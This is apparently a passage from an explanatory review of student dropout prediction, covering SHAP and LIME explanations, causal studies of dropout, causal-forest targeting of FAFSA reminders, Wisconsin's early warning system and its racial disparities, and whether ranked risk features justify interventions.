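Cohausz keeps the ordinary explanation methods and uses them as the first stage of a longer analysis.

1. Explain each at-risk student's prediction with SHAP or LIME and list up to ten important features.
2. Find the smallest set of changes that reverses the prediction. Numerical features move one standard deviation towards the average.
3. Group students with similar explanations, read the social science research on their features, and draw a causal graph that includes unmeasured influences.
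4. Turn the graph into a regression with the interactions it implies, and check whether the estimates agree with the theory.

Cohausz tested this on the artificial dataset of 26 features, in which the model predicted that 318 students would drop out. SHAP had assigned importance to seven of the eight features that have no effect on dropout, while LIME had done so for only one, so the later stages used LIME. LIME missed one feature with a real effect and two that matter only together. In the second stage, changing a single feature reversed the prediction for 302 of the 318 students, but for at least one of them, that feature had no effect on dropout.

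The final regression recovered most of the effects and their directions. However, Cohausz wrote the regression using knowledge of how the data were made, and put back the two features that LIME had missed. Cohausz acknowledges that this makes the test not very telling. It shows that the regression works when the theory behind it is correct, but a college can't assume that its own theory is correct.

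On the Mannheim course data, the model predicted that 26 students in the test set would drop out, and Cohausz based the causal graph on a group of 12 of these. In the regression, students who planned to sit the exam on the later resit date were more likely to drop out. The proposed explanation is that they forget material in the two months after lectures end, and Cohausz recommends encouraging students to take the first date. But a student who is already behind has good reason to choose the later date, and an earlier exam might make things worse for them. The regression has no direct measure of how well prepared students were. Cohausz notes that nobody has tested whether advice from the method benefits students.

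### Causal studies of engineering dropout

Three studies from the National University of Tucumán in Argentina estimate the effects of possible causes of dropout. *Early Academic Capital as the Causal Origin of Dropout* follows 16,868 engineering students who reached a second active term, and estimates the effect of having passed at most one subject by then. Two-thirds of the students were in this group, and 50.4 percent of them had dropped out within three years of enrolling, compared with 15.0 percent of the rest.

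The study adjusts this 35.4-point gap in two ways. Inverse probability weighting gives more weight to students whose progress was unusual for their enrolment record, and it yields an estimated effect of 27.4 points. G-estimation tests different effect sizes by subtracting each from the outcomes of the low-progress students, then selects the one that leaves outcomes unrelated to progress among students with similar records. This gives an estimate of 25.3 points, with a 95 percent interval from 23.6 to 26.9.

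That interval covers only sampling error. Both methods adjust for the same two variables, the number of subjects a student has enrolled in so far and the current course load. The records contain nothing about income or paid work, and the adjustment includes no measure of school preparation. Both methods would share any bias from these gaps, so their agreement, which the study presents as strong support, does not rule that bias out. A student who had already decided to leave would also pass few subjects, so that decision may explain part of the estimated effect.

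The study tests its sensitivity to hidden confounders by reporting an E-value of about 7. But its odds ratio and risk difference imply adjusted dropout rates of roughly 47 and 20 percent, which give a risk ratio of 2.4 and an E-value of about 4.2. The higher figure may come from putting the odds ratio of 3.62 into the formula as if it were a risk ratio, which gives 6.7. A single confounder would still have to be strong to reach 4.2, but school preparation, money and work could act together.

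Another assumption, called positivity, is that students of every kind could have ended up in either group. The estimated probability of low progress ranges from 0.189 to 0.999. The study treats the assumption as met because no probability is exactly 1, but at 0.999 only one comparable student in a thousand made better progress. The weights reached about 130 before the study capped them at 6.5. Capping makes the estimate less variable but leaves some confounding.

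Even with a perfect estimate, the university would not know what to do, because passing two subjects is not an action it can take. The study also concludes that early progress matters about twice as much as repeating algebra, whose effect it estimates at 12.7 points. The two estimates are not comparable, because the algebra estimate adjusts for much more of a student's history, including subjects already passed.

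*Regularity as Structural Amplifier, Not Trap* applies double machine learning to 1,343 civil engineering students. It estimates that each course a student is behind schedule after three semesters adds 1.67 percentage points to the risk of dropout. The analysis controls for courses passed and failed in the first year, which partly determine how far behind a student is, so the estimate may leave out much of the effect.

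The study's main claim is that falling behind harms less able students and hardly affects able ones. It measures being behind as expected courses minus completed courses, and ability as completed courses divided by expected courses. If nine courses are expected, a student who has completed eight is one behind with an ability score of 0.89, and a student who has completed three is six behind with a score of 0.33. When everyone has the same expected number, students who are equally far behind also have the same ability score, so the analysis can't compare able and less able students who are equally far behind. The result may instead mean that the first missed course matters less than the sixth.

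The third study asks whether staff strikes cause dropout. Students don't choose when strikes happen, so strikes are a better candidate for causal analysis than grades. In *Dual Stressors in Engineering Education*, Paz (2025) uses double machine learning to adjust for academic progress and finds no clear average effect of strikes on dropout two semesters later (p = 0.24). He does report that strikes do more harm to students who enrolled in years of high inflation, with an interaction estimate of 0.0625, a standard error of 0.2988 and a p-value of 0.0033. Those three numbers can't all be right, because that estimate and standard error would give a p-value of about 0.83.

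*Regularity as Structural Amplifier, Not Trap* reports the same analysis for what seem to be the same students, but its average effect of strikes is positive and significant (p = 0.0092), and its interaction is 0.7955, nearly 13 times as large. Both papers also report a placebo test in which a made-up strike variable has no effect. The test shows that the method doesn't find effects in pure noise, but it can't detect confounding, because a made-up variable has no confounders. The data also contain less independent variation than a sample of 1,343 students could provide, because everyone enrolled in a given semester has the same recorded exposure to strikes and there are only 16 entry years. Annual inflation rose from 6 to 53 percent over those years, so anything else that changed at the university during that time could look like an effect of inflation.

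### Accidents of assignment

When important confounders are missing from the records, Dillon and colleagues advise looking for some randomness in who received the intervention. That randomness can come from an experiment or, sometimes, by accident from ordinary administration.

Suppose a college offers tutoring to students with a grade average below 2.0. Students at 1.95 and 2.05 are nearly alike in motivation and everything else, so a jump in retention at the cut-off is probably due to the offer. Perdomo and colleagues used a cut-off this way to study the Wisconsin early warning system. The estimate applies to students near the cut-off, and it fails if staff adjust grades to move students across it.

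If the science faculty introduces tutoring a year before the arts faculty, the college can compare how retention changed in each over that year. This comparison, called difference-in-differences, works even if the faculties have different retention rates, as long as those rates would have changed by the same amount without the tutoring.

A college can also randomise encouragement while leaving tutoring open to all. Suppose it emails an invitation to a random half of its students. Of those who receive it, 40 percent see a tutor and 77.0 percent stay, compared with 10 percent and 75.5 percent of the rest. The email raised retention by 1.5 points by bringing an extra 30 of every 100 students to a tutor, so the effect on those students is

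$$\frac{0.770 - 0.755}{0.40 - 0.10} = 0.05$$

Motivation can't distort this result, because the students who got the email were chosen at random. But the calculation assumes that the email affects retention only by getting students to see a tutor, which would be false if the email also made them feel noticed. The five points also apply only to students whom an email can persuade, and those most at risk of leaving may be the least likely to open it.

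## Does directing help to high-risk students improve outcomes?

Sending help to the students most likely to fail or leave works best only if those students also respond to it most. In a large experiment with financial aid reminders in New York, those students responded less than others. Early warning systems in schools sort students by risk fairly accurately. In one trial, such a system reduced absence and course failure, but there is still no clear evidence that these systems raise graduation rates.

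### Risk and benefit

The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is the average effect of an action among students who share the characteristics $x$:

$$\tau(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x\right]$$

As before, $Y(1)$ is a student's outcome with the help and $Y(0)$ is the outcome without it. The effect of the help is $Y(1) - Y(0)$, but a risk score estimates only $Y(0)$.

Suppose a reminder adds 0.5 to every student's log-odds of renewing their financial aid. It would raise a student's chance of renewing from 5 percent to 8 percent, which is a change in log-odds from −2.94 to −2.44. Suppose also that a college can offer a session in which a staff member fills in the renewal form with the student, and that the session cuts the student's risk of not renewing by a quarter.

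| Chance of renewing without help | Gain from the reminder | Gain from the session |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0 points | 23.8 points |
| 50% | 12.2 points | 12.5 points |
| 95% | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |

Sorting by risk puts the higher-risk student first. That is the right order for the sessions, but a reminder helps the student at 50 percent risk four times as much as it helps the higher-risk student. The college can't tell from the risk scores which student a given kind of help will benefit more.

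### The New York reminder experiments

US students apply for federal aid on a form called the FAFSA, which they must renew every year. The City University of New York (CUNY) and ideas42, a behavioural science nonprofit, tested reminders on community college students who had not renewed by February. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2024) used the results to compare ways of choosing whom to remind.

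The 2017 experiment covered 25,167 students at three colleges and randomly assigned half of them to receive reminders. The 2018 experiment covered 40,638 students at five colleges and assigned 86 percent to receive them. All students got the colleges' usual emails. Students assigned to reminders also got extra emails and a series of texts between March and May, with information about where to find help, how quickly many people finish the form and what they could lose.

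In 2017, the reminders raised the share of students who filed by the 30 June priority deadline from 37 to 43 percent, a gain of 6.4 points with a standard error of 0.6. In 2018, the share rose from 38 to 50 percent, a gain of 12.1 points. A student can file on time and still leave, so these gains don't show that the reminders improved retention. But Athey and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Castleman and Page, in which similar texts raised second-year retention by 14 percent.

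### How a causal forest works

Athey and colleagues used a causal forest to find out who responded most. A causal forest is a collection of trees that split people into groups by the estimated effect of an action. An invented example with four equally large groups shows how these splits differ from those of an ordinary tree.

| Grades | Phone number on file | File without a reminder | File with a reminder | Effect |
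|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Current | 60% | 72% | +12 |
| High | Out of date | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Low | Current | 20% | 32% | +12 |
| Low | Out of date | 20% | 20% | 0 |

An ordinary tree trained on students without reminders would split on grades, because the phone number makes no difference to whether they file. A causal tree would split on the phone number, because the effect of reminders is 12 points on one side of that split and zero on the other. The two trees would rank the importance of these features in opposite orders.

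The causal forest in the New York study works as follows.

1. Draw a random sample of students, and cut it repeatedly so that the estimated effect of the reminder differs as much as possible between the groups. Stop when the groups reach a minimum size.
2. Do this 3,000 times.
3. For a student with characteristics $x$, give every student $i$ in the data a weight $w_i(x)$ according to how often the two end up in the same group.
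4. Subtract the weighted filing rate of the unreminded students from that of the reminded ones:

$$\hat\tau(x) = \frac{\sum_{T_i=1} w_i(x)\,Y_i}{\sum_{T_i=1} w_i(x)} - \frac{\sum_{T_i=0} w_i(x)\,Y_i}{\sum_{T_i=0} w_i(x)}$$

Here $T_i$ is 1 if student $i$ got the reminders. The forest never uses a student's own outcome to set that student's weight, a rule called honesty. Without this rule, the trees would split off groups where chance made the reminders look effective. Because the colleges assigned the reminders at random, the method doesn't have to adjust for confounders, as double machine learning on ordinary records does.

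The estimated effects ranged from about 0 to 15 points in 2017 and from 5 to 20 in 2018, with no sign that reminders discouraged anyone. But the estimates were noisy. When the forest predicted that two groups' effects differed by 10 points, the real difference was typically between 5.5 and 8. In one of the 2017 analyses, the quarter of students with the highest predicted effects gained slightly less than the next quarter. This was one of the larger experiments in higher education, so a college with a trial of 2,000 students should expect much noisier estimates.

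### Which half should get the reminders?

Athey and colleagues then asked what would have happened if CUNY had reminded only half the students, chosen by various rules. They could work this out without a second experiment. Suppose a rule selects 500 of 1,000 students, and a coin flip had already decided who got reminders. About 250 of the selected students got them, and 120 of these filed (48 percent). About 250 of the students the rule passed over did not get them, and 85 of these filed (34 percent). Since the coin flip makes both groups typical, following the rule would have produced a filing rate of 0.5 × 48 + 0.5 × 34 = 41 percent. In general,

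$$\mathbb{E}[Y(\pi)] = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi(X)\,\frac{T}{p}\,Y + (1-\pi(X))\,\frac{1-T}{1-p}\,Y\right]$$

where $\pi(X)$ is 1 for students the rule selects and $p$ is the share assigned to reminders. The researchers used a refined version that also adjusts for students' characteristics. They divided the students into ten parts and tested each rule only on the part they had left out when training it.

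The next table gives the 2017 results based on information available before the semester. The gain from reminding everyone is 6.9 points with the adjustment and 6.4 without it. The rates for a random half, the simple model and everyone are calculated from the published shares.

| Who gets reminders | Share who file on time | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 36.5% | 0 |
| The half least likely to file | about 38.5% | under a third |
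| A random half | about 39.9% | 50% |
| The half chosen by the causal forest | 41.2% | 68% |
| The half chosen by a simple model built on baseline predictions | about 41.6% | about 75% |
| Everyone | about 43.4% | 100% |

Sending reminders to the students least likely to file did worse than choosing recipients at random. Judging from the figures, reminders raised filing by about 4 percentage points among these students and by nearly 10 among the rest. Athey and colleagues suggest that a text message is a weak prompt that works on people who are already close to filing.

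The simple model starts with a random forest that predicts each student's chance of filing without reminders. It then assumes, as in the first example of this section, that a reminder adds the same amount $\beta$ to everyone's log-odds:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{file}) = \hat\alpha + \hat\alpha_f\,\text{logit}\,\hat f(x) + \hat\beta\,t$$

Here $\hat f(x)$ is the predicted chance of filing without reminders and $t$ is 1 for a reminded student. The model ranks students with moderate chances first for reminders and those with low chances last. It estimates only one number for the effect, whereas the forest estimates a separate effect for every kind of student, which probably explains why the model did better. The 95 percent intervals overlap (67 to 84 percent for the model and 60 to 77 for the forest), so it is less certain that the model beats the forest than that the risk-based rule fails.

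The advantage may not hold for other programmes. In simulations based on the same students, the simple model did well when effects varied little, and the forest did better when they varied a lot. Halving the sample made the forest worse relative to the simple model. A hybrid that fed the forest's estimates into the simple model performed nearly as well as the better of the two in most settings.

The reminder texts are cheap and seem to have harmed nobody, so CUNY could send them to everyone. How students are chosen matters more for tutoring or grants, and the New York results don't show who would benefit most from those.

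### The forest's own importance ranking

Athey and colleagues also ranked the features in the causal forest by how often the trees split on each one, giving more weight to splits near the top. Age, grade average, credits attempted and credits earned ranked highest. They note that the ranking doesn't show the direction or size of any difference in effect.

The importance ranking also understated enrolment, which turned out to matter a lot. Some students had dropped out by the time the reminders went out, and the reminders had a much smaller effect on them. A tree can split on enrolment only once along any path, because enrolment has only two values, but it can split on grade average many times. The researchers noticed enrolment only when they looked separately at yes-or-no features. Dividing students by enrolment separated larger effects from smaller ones about as well as dividing them into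 groups of the same size using the forest's own predictions.

A ranking of this kind can help a college decide which students to remind, even if it includes features nobody can change, such as age. But it isn't a list of things to fix. In the example with phone numbers, updating a student's number does nothing by itself. It can make the reminder work, but it might not if an out-of-date number is merely a sign that the student has lost touch with the college.

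### Retention offers to customers

Companies had the same problem earlier, because they also send offers to the customers who seem most likely to leave. Ascarza (2018, *Retention Futility*) analysed two field experiments and found that the customers at highest risk were not necessarily the best to target. In one, a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted customers an offer of extra credit. In the other, a North American membership organisation added a gift to its renewal letter.

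In both cases, a random subset of customers received the offer, and Ascarza used forests of decision trees to estimate who responded to it. Choosing customers by this sensitivity instead of by risk reduced the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points, according to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for "Retention Futility"*. Targeting the highest-risk customers sometimes increased departures. Neither company ran the two rules side by side. The comparison comes from simulations on the experimental data, like the New York one, as Grewal (2019) explains in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*.

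An offer may drive people away by prompting them to reconsider something they had been paying for out of habit. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* reports an experiment in which a company encouraged customers to switch to the plan that would cost them least. Over the next three months, 10 percent of them left, compared with 6 percent of the customers it did not contact. *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) reports a newer randomised test in which customers with very low retention scores reacted badly to retention messages, perhaps because they found them intrusive. The better policy contacted only 6.47 percent of customers. In that test, a causal forest that used all the customer data performed better than a model that used only the retention score, the reverse of the New York result.

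A student who has half decided to leave might react similarly to an email about being at risk, although none of these experiments tested students. Unlike a phone company, a college also has a duty to the people it may lose.

### When risk is a reasonable guide

Estimating who benefits requires an experiment, and a large one. Suppose a college gives tutors to a random half of 1,000 students, about 80 percent of whom stay enrolled, and wants to compare the effect in two groups of 500. Each group has 250 students with a tutor and 250 without, so the standard error of the effect in a group is

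$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{250} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{250}} = 0.036$$

or 3.6 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the groups is 5.1 points, which makes a 95 percent interval about 10 points wide on either side. If tutoring raised retention by five points in one group and did nothing in the other, the college would probably not notice. It can estimate risk far more precisely, from years of ordinary records.

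Fernández-Loría and Provost (2022), cited by Athey and colleagues, found that predicted outcomes can be the better guide when estimates of effects are this noisy. But the college still has to know whether help has more effect on students with high or low predicted outcomes. In New York, both rules seemed plausible beforehand, but reminding the students least likely to file worked badly, while reminding those most likely to file would have worked well.

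Knowing how a form of help works can sometimes show which students would benefit most. If a college pays students' overdue bills, the benefit should be greatest among those most likely to leave because they can't pay. A general risk score is a weaker guide to who these students are, because it also reflects illness, boredom and plans to transfer.

Colleges may also want to help the worst-off students first out of fairness. In New York, this would have produced about 4 extra filers per 100 reminders instead of nearly 10, which makes sense if the college values an extra filer among the worst-off about two and a half times as much as one among other students. Athey and colleagues point out that the estimates can also show which students the current help fails to reach, so that someone can design something better for them.

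### Wisconsin's early warning system

Wisconsin began piloting its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012. The system uses an ensemble of models, including gradient-boosted trees, to predict from more than 40 features whether a pupil in the middle grades will finish high school on time. Perdomo and colleagues checked its predictions for roughly 215,000 eighth-graders whose outcomes were known.

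The labels separated pupils well by risk. About 97 percent of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of those labelled moderate and fewer than 70 percent of those labelled high. The scores had an AUC of 0.80. They underestimated pupils' chances of graduating throughout, but pupils with higher scores graduated more often.

The researchers used the cut-offs between labels to estimate whether the labels helped. A pupil is labeled high-risk if the predicted chance of graduating, plus a margin of about 3 points, is below 78.5 percent. Schools are supposed to prioritize pupils just below that line over those just above it. Among 1,888 pupils within one point of the line, in districts that had used the system, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 points (95 percent interval −2.0 to 11.6). At the line between low and moderate risk, the estimate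 was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

The label may therefore have had no effect or a large one, though the interval makes a large harm unlikely near the cut-off, even counting any discouragement from the label itself. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, schools were free to set their own threshold. Where they did, students on either side of the official cut-off would not have been treated differently, and the estimate would be too small.

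A label can help only through what follows from it. For pupils at the cut-off, roughly,

$$\text{effect of the label} = \text{share who get extra help because of it} \times \text{effect of that help}$$

Labelling students high-risk would raise their graduation rate by 3 points if 30 percent of them got extra help that raised their chance of graduating by 10 points, or if all of them got help that raised it by 3. Perdomo and colleagues could see which districts logged on (about two-thirds in a typical year) but not what counsellors then did, so they could not tell whether a few students got useful help or many got weak help.

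*Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, by The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, reports a survey of Wisconsin's more than 400 school districts. Of the 80 that replied, 38 percent said they used the state's dropout predictions. One superintendent said that the state "just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'" In Racine, middle schools once used the scores to select pupils for a programme that included sending disruptive pupils to a separate classroom, which a counsellor would be unlikely to recommend for someone at risk of dropping out.

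The department was also short of money. In 2011, it asked for $20 million to send directly to struggling districts. The governor cut that request along with nearly $800 million of school funding, and the department turned to prediction instead.

The state's dashboard also gave each pupil separate risk levels for attendance, behaviour, changes of school and test results, all labelled as malleable. More than 20 days of absence counted as high risk. A counsellor could read these levels as a list of things to fix. The cut-off study tested only the overall label, so it offers no evidence that working on a pupil's worst area helped.

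### False alarms and race

The Markup reported that when DEWS predicted a pupil would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time, and at significantly higher rates for Black and Hispanic pupils than for White pupils. It also reported that the state had known since 2021 that the predictions were unfair. Many school staff did not know that race was among the inputs.

The first figure is less of a problem for deciding whom to call than it sounds. About 90 percent of Wisconsin pupils graduate on time, so even a group with three times the usual risk consists mostly of future graduates. The figure is a serious problem if teachers treat the label as a forecast. Pupils told The Markup that the label was stigmatising, and in its *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Maurice Newton, who was then working three jobs while earning college credits, called it "unmotivating".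 Newton and his co-author first learned of the system when a reporter contacted them, so their account is better evidence of how such a label feels than of its effect on graduation.

Perdomo and colleagues found a disparity that seems to be in the opposite direction. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80 percent, White pupils had scores of around 0.35 and non-White pupils around 0.60. A counsellor who worked down the list from the lowest score would reach the White pupils first, although both groups were equally at risk.

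Both complaints can be true of one system, as two invented groups of 1,000 pupils show.

| | Flagged | Flagged but graduate | All who graduate | Flags that are wrong | Graduates who were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 260 | 800 | 65% | 32.5% |
| Group B | 50 | 40 | 962 | 80% | 4% |

In group A, a third of the pupils who go on to graduate are flagged as high-risk, compared with 4 percent in group B. But flagged pupils in group B are less likely to need help than those in group A, and they take places that could have gone to group A pupils at greater risk. Correcting the scores so that equal scores mean equal risk would give more places to group A, but it would also flag more of its future graduates. Whether it is worse to flag future graduates or to miss pupils at greater risk depends on whether being flagged brings help or stigma.

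When asked whether the system was racist, a spokesperson for the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction said no and described it as "math that reflects our systems". In September 2023, García Mathewson reported in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* that the department was studying its early warning systems and considering changes. On 12 October, the department removed the scores from its dashboards. In a letter to districts, it described the removal as a pause to explore tools that meet current needs, and did not mention the investigation or the cut-off study. In August 2026, its website still listed the scores as unavailable.

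### Choosing schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin could have directed help just as well without scoring individuals. They trained two boosted-tree models, one with all the features and one with only facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and average test scores. Among the 11 percent of pupils that each model rated most at risk, 61 percent of those on the full model's list graduated on time, compared with 68 percent of those on the school-level model's list. If some form of help adds five percentage points to the graduation chance of any pupil whose chance is well below 95 percent, both lists would produce the same number of extra graduates.

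The conclusion depends on that assumption about the effect. If the help instead prevented a quarter of dropouts, it would produce about 98 extra graduates per 1,000 pupils on the first list and 80 per 1,000 on the second, so using the school-level list would lose nearly a fifth of the benefit. That loss may be acceptable for a system that needs no individual records.

School-level targeting also allows help that can't be given to individual pupils, such as smaller classes. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10 percent of its dropouts. The main drawback is that this approach overlooks struggling pupils in good schools. About 10 percent of pupils in the test data were missing from the school-level list even though the full model put their chance of graduating below 90 percent. The approach also depends on how segregated Wisconsin's schools are, and Perdomo and colleagues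 warn against applying it in places as different as New York City.

García Mathewson also argues that US law requires a government body to have a compelling purpose and a narrowly tailored method when it treats people differently by race. Preventing dropout may be such a purpose, but the defence is weak if nobody can show that the system prevents dropout. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union recommends using aggregate data wherever they are sufficient, because they protect privacy.

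### Randomised trials of early warning systems

A trial that assigns whole schools to an early warning system tests the flags, the staff's response and the help together. Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017), in *Getting students on track for graduation*, assigned 37 high schools in three Midwestern states to start using such a system in 2014 and 36 others to wait a year. The schools had 37,671 first- and second-year pupils.

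| After one year | Schools with the system | Other schools | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed at least 10% of teaching time | 10% | 14% | Yes |
| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% | Yes |
| Grade average of 2.0 or lower | 17% | 19% | No |
| Suspended at least once | 9% | 9% | No |
| Too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% | No |

Perdomo and colleagues mention only the improvement in absence when they summarise this trial, but course failure fell by as much. The mean grade average was also higher, at 2.98 compared with 2.87.

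The cause of these gains is unclear. Nearly all the schools using the system carried out little of its seven-step process. They did not review data more often than the other schools, and they did not offer more or different interventions. They were more likely to have a team responsible for at-risk pupils, so perhaps the same help reached pupils who needed it more. AIR's *New Study Shows Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System Helps Get Students on Path to Graduation* reports that schools found the system time-consuming to run. A school with more staff time might have seen larger effects, but the trial can't show this.

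Absence and course failure also tend to rank high in dropout models. Faria and colleagues note that the research linking them to graduation is correlational, so nobody yet knows whether reducing them produces more graduates. In this trial, both fell by four or five points in a year, but the share of pupils short of credits did not change. The trial may have been too short to affect that share, since a pupil can fail one course and still have enough credits.

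Perdomo and colleagues report that a later trial by Mac Iver and colleagues (2019), with 41 schools over two years, reached similar conclusions. At a Dutch university, Plak and colleagues (2022) randomised whether student counsellors received risk information about first-year students. The model identified students at risk, but counselling with this information did not significantly reduce dropout. The failure lay in what counsellors could do with the information or in how they used it.

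Trials of intensive advising suggest that the help matters more than the risk score. In CUNY's ASAP programme, community college students get frequent meetings with an adviser who has a small caseload, free public transport, and money for any tuition their aid doesn't cover. In a randomised trial by the research organisation MDRC, 40 percent of students offered the programme graduated within three years, compared with 22 percent of the control group. The programme admitted students by broad criteria such as low income and did not use a risk model. Because the programme combines several kinds of support, the trial can't show which of them raised the graduation rate.

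Advising guided by predictive analytics has a weaker record. Georgia State led a trial with about 10,000 low-income and first-generation students at 11 US universities, in which advisers used analytics to decide when to intervene. The research organisation Ithaka S+R evaluated the trial and found no clear improvement across the universities as a whole, although students at Georgia State did benefit. Georgia State already had years of experience with such advising and the staff to act on its alerts, while the other universities were still building up both.

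## What must be checked before a ranking shapes an intervention?

How much a college has to check depends on what it wants to do with the ranking. It needs little evidence to ask a student about her logins, but it needs a good estimate of tutoring's effect before cutting the tutoring budget because tutoring ranks last.

| Use of the ranking | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Finding leaked or forbidden features | The model relies on the feature |
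| Deciding what data to collect | The feature improves predictions for new students |
| Choosing what to ask a student | The feature is associated with leaving |
| Shortlisting actions for a trial | The action could plausibly keep students enrolled |
| Assigning a remedy, cutting a service or judging a programme | The estimated effect is large enough to justify the decision |

Only the last two rows involve a claim about causes. An analyst who finds the end date of a registration hold at the top of a ranking, as in the Moroccan study, has probably found a leak, whether or not holds affect students. A ranking is less useful for ruling out a problem. If a college forbids the use of race, the absence of race from the ranking is weak evidence that the model ignores it, because postcode, school and funding source can together act as a proxy even if each gets a modest score. A better test is to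 train a second model to predict race from the remaining features. If its predictions are accurate, the retention model still has access to information about race.

For data collection, Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor who wants to know whether one biomarker is worth measuring when others are available. They describe relative feature importance, a variant of permutation importance that measures what a feature adds to any chosen set of other features. A college could use it to find out whether a long entry questionnaire adds anything to the data it already has by week four.

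A ranking can also help advisers decide what to ask students. If few logins are associated with leaving, an adviser can ask a student whether anything gets in the way of using the course site. If nothing does, the question has taken only a minute. *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction* (2024) proposes a similar role for a whole model, as an inexpensive, imperfect first screen that shows which students need a closer look.

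### When a prediction is enough

Some decisions need only a prediction. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare two policymakers. One faces a drought and is considering a rain dance, which is worth paying for only if it causes rain. The other sees clouds and is considering an umbrella. Umbrellas have no effect on rain, so the second policymaker needs to know only how likely rain is.

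Write $X_0$ for the decision, $Y$ for the outcome and $\pi$ for the payoff. A change in the decision affects the payoff in two ways:

$$\frac{d\pi}{dX_0} = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y) + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}$$

The first term is the direct value of the decision, such as staying dry. It depends on $Y$, so estimating it requires predicting $Y$. The second term is the decision's effect on the outcome, multiplied by what the outcome is worth, and estimating it requires causal evidence. Only the first term matters when deciding whether to carry an umbrella, and only the second matters when deciding whether to do a rain dance.

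Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement, which benefits only patients who live long enough to recover. They used insurance claims from before the operation to predict which older Americans would die one to twelve months after it. They left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them. In their simulation, replacing the riskiest 10 percent with eligible patients at moderate risk would avert 10,512 futile operations a year, but it would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived. Even this problem needed some causal knowledge, because the researchers had to check that the riskiest patients were not also the ones who would gain most from surgery. They used visits for joint pain as rough evidence.

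A college can make a few of its decisions from a forecast alone. To decide how many second-year laboratory places to provide, it needs to predict how many students will return, and the number of places will hardly affect how many do. Tutoring is meant to change whether a student stays, so deciding whether to offer it requires an estimate of its effect.

The programme for APPAM's *Super Session* (2019), a policy research conference session that Ludwig organised, rightly lists "Which students are most likely to drop out?" among the questions that call for prediction, but the answer doesn't settle what to do. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) argues that choosing actions from predictions assumes that knowing the true outcome would be enough to make the best decision. Even if a college knew for certain that a student would leave, it would still not know whether to offer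 her a tutor, a grant or a phone call.

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe an exception, which they call a sufficient action, in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. If one available action improves the outcome for everybody, prediction is enough to target it. Their example is outreach in Los Angeles that gives cash to people likely to become homeless, provided the sum is large enough to prevent homelessness in nearly every case. Few retention interventions are as reliable. Paying off a small debt that blocks registration may come close for students who would register if the debt were cleared.

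A forecast can be good enough for one decision but not for another. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest predicting how long a worker will be unemployed to help the worker decide how much to save. US unemployment agencies use similar predictions to decide who must attend job-search services and training. Liu and colleagues report that Black and others examined this practice in 2003 and found that predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. A better forecast could not fix this, and the model they studied already predicted better than those of other states.

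### Features nobody can change

Race, age and parental income appear in many retention models, and a college can't change any of them. A high rank for one of them may still reveal something about the college. *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* (Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2023) describes a case from the early years of a learning analytics conference. Adding students' race to a model improved its predictions of course grades, because students from a historically disadvantaged group got lower final grades than others with the same assignment grades and participation. Baker and colleagues attribute the gap to biased grading, though unrecorded exam results might explain part of it. In either case, the university should look at its own teaching and marking. Telling instructors that these students are "at risk" could reinforce the bias.

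A high rank for parental income might prompt a college to check whether its grants arrive before rent is due, but neither an adviser nor the student can change that income. Including fixed features can also make a risk score less useful for tracking a student's progress. If a student's attendance improves after she gets help, the part of her score that comes from her race doesn't change. Baker and colleagues call this "a form of demographic destiny". They also warn that including a fixed feature can reduce the weight a model gives to one that a school could act on. For example, if homelessness lowers both attendance and graduation, a model that includes homelessness may give less weight to attendance.

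A feature the college cannot change can still help it decide who gets a particular kind of support. Parental income can determine who qualifies for a grant, and age may indicate who would use evening childcare. The college is then changing the student's finances or childcare, and it still needs evidence that this change improves retention.

Researchers disagree about whether to include demographic features in the model, and the evidence on accuracy is mixed. Baker and colleagues cite one study in which race improved predictions of college grades and others in which demographic features made predictions worse or no better. Yu and colleagues, who ran two of those studies, still want to include the features because leaving them out can hide structural inequality. Baker and colleagues reply that group-level statistics reveal such inequality better, and that demographic data are best used to check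 whether the model is fair to each group. For a tool that advisers use with individual students, leaving these features out of the model and using the data only for that check seems the better default. But if the check shows that the model misjudges a group, leaving the feature out may no longer be the fairer choice.

Some features that look fixed are partly under a school's control. Schools teach English to pupils who are still learning it, and a pupil may be older than her classmates because the school made her repeat a year.

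### Is the pattern real?

A hypothetical college enrols 1,200 new students a year, and its boosted-tree model ranks "few logins" first. The dean proposes automatic reminders to log in. Before the college sends them, an analyst checks whether the pattern holds for the students they are meant to help.

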